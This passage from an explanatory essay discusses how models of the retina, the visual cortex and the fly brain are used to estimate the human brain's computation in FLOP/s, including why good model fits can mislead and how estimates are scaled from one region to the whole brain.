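Modellers of the visual cortex have a harder problem, because nobody knows exactly what each area is for. One approach is to train a network on a task the animal might also need to do, such as naming objects in photographs, and check whether the network's units behave like neurons. Carlsmith describes several such studies in monkeys. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in a late visual area with a network trained to recognise objects. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues accounted for 51.6% in the primary visual cortex (V1) with a similar network, and for 49.8% with a three-layer network trained directly on the recordings. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that drive neurons in another area, V4, beyond their natural range, which is a stronger test because it uses the model to control the neurons and not just to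 describe them.

The explainable part of the variance is small in V1. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons and kept the 166 in which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance. In these neurons, the image accounted for about 28% on average, and the best network captured about half of that, or roughly 14% of all their variation. The rest includes noise and signals the experiment didn't control, such as the animal's movements. In mice, V1 even responds differently to the same picture depending on where the animal thinks it is in a maze.

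The largest recent model learns directly from recordings of real neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. The model is an ordinary artificial network that also takes account of the mouse's eye position, running and pupil size. It doesn't represent individual synapses or dendrites. They trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

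For new mice, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to reach a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 with the responses to new videos, which is about 42% of the explainable variance. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial images absent from its training data, which earlier models had predicted poorly. In one test with drifting striped patches, it reached a correlation of 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of recorded responses to videos.

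Such a model is good evidence that a network with no biological detail can learn much of what these neurons respond to. It doesn't establish the minimum computation needed, because its designers wanted accuracy and got most of their improvement from more data. Smaller models could set a tighter limit on that minimum. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* fits V1 neurons in mice and monkeys with networks of only two layers.

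### Why good fits can mislead

Models succeed most often in circuits whose inputs and outputs are easy to measure. Shiu and colleagues chose the feeding circuit partly because its taste neurons and motor neurons all lie inside the mapped tissue, whereas many other circuits send their commands out through neurons that the map cuts off. The retina has a clear input (light) and a clear output (the optic nerve). Most of the cortex has no clear input or output, so nobody could tell whether a simple model had failed in the circuits that might need complicated ones.

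Selection also happens within an experiment. The study with two-layer models recorded 29,608 neurons in mice and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. This is reasonable because a model whose only input is the image can't predict activity that doesn't depend on the image. But the excluded half may do something other than respond to images, and the accuracy of the fits doesn't apply to them.

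A model can also explain much of the variance and still fail at the task. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that one trivial fact about a computer could account for half of the variance in its transistors' activity. Whether the computer is switched on would be such a fact, but knowing it doesn't help explain how the computer adds. Conversely, a model that misses half of the variance may have missed only variation that doesn't affect behaviour. Having the model perform a task would settle the question. Chris Eliasmith's networks of integrate-and-fire neurons can recognise written numbers and continue sequences of them, though these are modest tasks. Artificial retinas would be a better test, since a patient could say whether the model works. There were no very good ones when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, and Meister thought the obstacle was making the right connections to the optic nerve, not computation.

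Fitted parameters can compensate for biology that a model leaves out. In the fly, hunger changes how sensitive the sugar-sensing neurons are. A model with one fixed synaptic strength and no internal state describes a fly at one level of hunger, and would need different settings for another. Neuromodulators cause the same problem in the crab. Testing the model on a second circuit without re-tuning helps rule out this kind of compensation, so the fly's grooming circuit is better evidence for the model than the feeding circuit used to set the synaptic strength. A model fitted to a human brain would have many more free parameters, and therefore more ways to compensate for missing biology.

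Finally, a model that works in one setting may fail in another. Retina models that do well on artificial patterns often do worse on natural scenes. Object-recognition networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on photographs of ordinary objects in unusual positions and settings than on standard tests (Barbu et al., 2019). Newer networks have recovered much of that loss, partly by being larger, so a narrow version of a task may need much less computation than the full task.

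### From one region to the whole brain

To turn a region's FLOP/s into an estimate for the whole brain, you multiply by how many times larger the brain is than the region. That ratio depends on how you measure size. The table shows Carlsmith's figures for the retina.

| What is scaled | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the salamander network's 1e13 | From the primate network's 1e14 |
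|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

The results range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The choice of model accounts for five of these eight orders of magnitude, and the choice of measure accounts for the other three. Synapses are probably the best measure, because synaptic events account for most of the computation in most estimates for the brain. By this measure, Moravec's figure is about one calculation per second for each of the retina's roughly 1e9 synapses. The standard estimate gives the same rate for a synapse that receives one spike per second, at one FLOP per spike.

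However, the retina changes less with experience than the cortex does and has far fewer feedback loops, so the cortex may do more computation per synapse. Moravec argued instead that evolution probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

Scaling up from the visual cortex is even less certain. Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that uses 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. For his middle estimate, he supposes that naming objects takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the classifier does the work of 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He also supposes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation, or 1e12 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the share of the brain gives 1e15 to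 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses for these values give totals from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

The weakest step is estimating what share of the cortex a classifier matches, since the cortex does many things and the classifier does only one of them. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Estimates based on other tasks have the same problem. Eric Drexler's, from speech recognition and translation software, are 1e12 and 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain, and Ray Kurzweil's, from locating sounds, is 1e14 FLOP/s.

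The fly model avoids the problem of shares because it covers the whole central brain. Scaling it up by the number of neurons gives 5e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s for a human brain. This is not independent of the integrate-and-fire estimate, since both use the same FLOP/s per neuron. But the fly model adds evidence that such simple neurons can carry a signal from the senses to the muscles and get it right most of the time. The model doesn't learn, however, and its neurons average about 400 synapses each, compared with Lennie's figure of 17,500 for the human cortex. Larger dendrites have more room for nonlinear effects, so a simplification that works in a fly could fail in a person.
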